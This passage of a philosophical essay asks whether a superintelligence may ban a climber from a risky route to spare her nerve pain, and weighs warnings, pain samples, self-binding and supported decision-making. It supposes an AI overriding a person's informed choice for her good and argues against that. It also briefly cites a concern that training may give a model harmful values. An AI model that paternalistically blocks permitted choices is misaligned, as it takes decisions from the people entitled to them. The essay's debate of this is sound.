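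The climber dreads pain and has wanted to reach the summit for twenty years. A machine that inferred her wishes from her choices would leave the route open. A machine that tried to make her wishes consistent might treat the dread as her real preference and the ambition as a fixation, or the other way round. These machines could all predict her pain equally well.

Gloor's argument means the superintelligence can't present the ban as something it simply perceived in the pain. The argument doesn't show that a ban would be wrong, since people also get many of their values from parents and teachers they did not choose. If the superintelligence could not persuade people, they would have to decide whether to trust the way they had set it up or their own sense of which outcomes are unacceptable. Gloor notes that someone who trusted their own sense could dismiss the verdict as one interpretation of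 what people should value, based on judgement calls by the superintelligence's creators.

Teams with very different moral views could build separate machines as a partial check. If all the machines closed the route, the ban would be less likely to depend on one team's assumptions, though the teams might still share a mistake.

### Humans who try to help ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines memoirs by humans whose purpose is to serve ants. In one, humans have come to find killing anteaters deeply satisfying, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. The ants cannot complain about the farms, because they could never understand what an anteater farm is.

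In another memoir, the humans try to work out what ants would want if ants understood what humans understand. Asking the ants is hopeless, so a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" interprets the ants' behaviour. After some controversy, it decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster.

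Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want here, since ants that could understand the options would no longer be much like ants. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But then it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants, based little on the ants' concepts or desires.

A superintelligence that banned climbing because of the pain would risk making the same mistake. It can ask the climber what she wants, unless she understands the pain so little that her words are a poor guide to what she would want if she did understand it. In that case it has to guess, as the Council does. If she understands that little, the superintelligence has a reason to overrule her, but it also lacks some of the best evidence about what she would want.

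Still, the climber is much easier to consult than an ant. Conitzer considers the possibility that humans could, with effort and help, contribute usefully even to a superintelligence's decisions. He is sceptical, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can comprehend. Nerve pain isn't obviously beyond that limit, since many people have had it and can talk about it.

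Conitzer also thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence may be more likely than humans to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether people would still accept its conclusions if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

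### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies already publish rules about respecting people's choices, though they write them for models that people can still correct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. In an example much like the climber, someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, and Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists human agency as one of the five, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism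 or worse". The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but its guess about what the user would choose after more thought does not count as the user's choice.

By that standard, the superintelligence could not justify closing the route by saying that the climber *would* agree if she felt the pain. Askell and colleagues add a safeguard relevant to self-confirming claims. They want Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training may have given it harmful values or mistaken views. The companies are describing what they want, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave that way. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers too obvious to give much guidance in difficult cases. The rules are also builders' choices of the kind Gloor describes, and another company could choose differently.

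### Warn her

Mill would let a bystander seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The climber has been planning for months, so the superintelligence has time to begin by telling her what it knows.

A useful warning would give more than the figure of 1 in 200, such as what patients say about the third year of the pain, how well the treatments work, and how much more pain people tend to accept when they have never felt it. It should also include patients whose lives went fairly well despite the pain. A superintelligence could probably frighten almost anyone into staying at home by telling only the worst of the true stories. To guard against this, it could show the warning to her climbing partner and let him add whatever he thinks is missing.

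In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans may inform ants but may not intervene. They tell the ants where the predators are, but some ants still die because knowing this does not help them escape. The humans can't explain infectious disease at all, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. This is a good reason to let a superintelligence do more than give advice in some situations. If it discovered an epidemic that no human could understand, many people would want it to intervene. But the climber can understand a warning about pain and act on it by staying at home.

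### Offer her a sample

If words don't convey enough, the superintelligence could offer the climber thirty seconds of the pain, which could teach her something no description would. If 200 climbers accepted, they would experience 100 minutes of pain in total, whereas the climb would be expected to cause one of them five years of it.

A sample of extreme pain could itself injure or coerce her. Even a short burst might leave her with nightmares or panic, and it could conceivably make her nerves more sensitive. Under the International Association for the Study of Pain's ethical guidelines for research on humans, volunteers should be able to stop a painful stimulus at will. The climber should have that protection too, but it would limit what she could learn, since nerve pain is so terrible partly because the patient can't switch it off. A sample she couldn't stop would be more realistic but also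 much closer to torture.

Torturers use pain to change people's minds, and good intentions alone wouldn't make it acceptable for the superintelligence to give a climber a sample of nerve pain. She must be free to refuse it and still climb, because closing the route to anyone who refused would make nerve pain a condition of reaching the summit. The superintelligence also shouldn't keep offering the sample until she gives in.

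It is also unclear whether she can consent to the sample. According to the competence premise, she is unfit to accept a 1 in 200 chance of nerve pain because she doesn't know what it is like. If so, she also seems unfit to accept the certainty of it, even for thirty seconds. The best solution is probably to start with a very weak sample and increase it only when she asks, so that each step gives her a fair idea of the next. But a superintelligence that accepted her consent on these terms would be conceding that people can make sound decisions about pains they have not yet felt, at least when they can stop.

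The sample might also frighten her without helping her understand much. If she came away unwilling to climb, drive or see a dentist, it would seem to have made her afraid of risk in general. She should wait until the fear has faded before deciding, and remember that she can't learn from thirty seconds what five years would do to her friendships, or how far she might adapt. She would learn more from a longer sample, but it would also do more harm. If all 200 climbers took a day-long sample, they would suffer 200 days of pain in total to learn about a risk expected to cause them about 1,825 days of it.

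A few climbers could volunteer to try the sample and describe it to the others, who would learn less but would not have to feel any pain.

### Let her bind herself

After the warning and the sample, the climber may want the superintelligence to hold her to a decision. Gerald Dworkin's essay on paternalism uses the example of Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. Similarly, Dutch law lets some people with recurring mental illness make a statement, while they are well, asking for treatment they expect to refuse when they are ill.

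Mountaineers already make a milder version of this agreement when they set a time to turn back, wherever they are. A climber just below the summit may be exhausted and short of oxygen, and she will badly want to go on, so she can choose the time better before the climb. If she asks the superintelligence to enforce it, it will be acting on her authority when it stops her.

An agreement in January to forbid the whole climb in June is different, because in June she will be just as clear-headed and may know more. She should therefore be able to cancel it, perhaps after a day's delay, as in Pettit's example of the drinker who gives a friend his key. She should also hear the warning before she signs. Otherwise she binds herself in the same ignorance that was supposed to make her choice to climb unreliable.

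Advance agreements could also test the superintelligence's claim. If most well-informed climbers freely asked it to keep them off the mountain, that would be strong evidence that people had been misjudging the risk. If hardly any did, the superintelligence would need a good explanation for why so few had asked.

### Help her decide

If the superintelligence still thinks that she can't weigh the risk properly by herself, disability law offers an alternative to deciding for her. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. A supporter might explain the options, help her think about what matters to her, or tell other people what she has decided, but she still makes the decision.

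In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to replace systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person with systems of support. If nobody can find out what a person wants even after a serious effort, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests. Critics ask what support could mean for someone in a coma or an acute psychosis. Canada and Australia have formally stated that they may continue to let others decide in some cases.

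The climber's case is very different from those cases, because she would pass the ordinary legal test of capacity and can say what she wants. Even if the superintelligence were right that every human is disabled compared with it, Article 12 would support helping her to decide rather than treating her as a child.

She could choose her sister and a former patient as supporters, and the superintelligence too if she trusted it. She should be able to dismiss any of them. Article 12 also calls for safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, which are especially important with a supporter that might know which question would make her give up. If the superintelligence felt her pain as its own, it would have a conflict of interest. It could prepare the information, and her human supporters could talk it over with her. An independent body could review what the superintelligence had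 told her.

### If she still wants to go

Suppose the climber has heard the warning, felt the sample and agreed to turn back at two. She has also spent an evening talking to her sister and to a man who had nerve pain for six years. She now thinks the pain would be far worse than she had imagined.

On the earlier figures, if she had thought the summit worth ten days of nerve pain before the correction, she would probably now stay home, and the superintelligence would not need a ban. If she had thought it worth thirty, she would still want to go. A ban would therefore mostly affect people who still wanted to go after the correction.

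The superintelligence could still restrict her in a few cases. It could enforce the two o'clock limit, since she asked it to. If she arrived at the foot of the route feverish and confused, it could hold her back until she recovered. It could also stop her for a few minutes if the route had become more dangerous overnight and she had not heard.

None of these steps could teach her what five years of the pain are like. If that ignorance were enough to justify a ban, only people who had already suffered for years could be free to take the risk. The superintelligence might also think that she still gives the pain too little weight. It could tell her so, but by now she has a good idea of what she is risking, and they disagree about how much a summit is worth.
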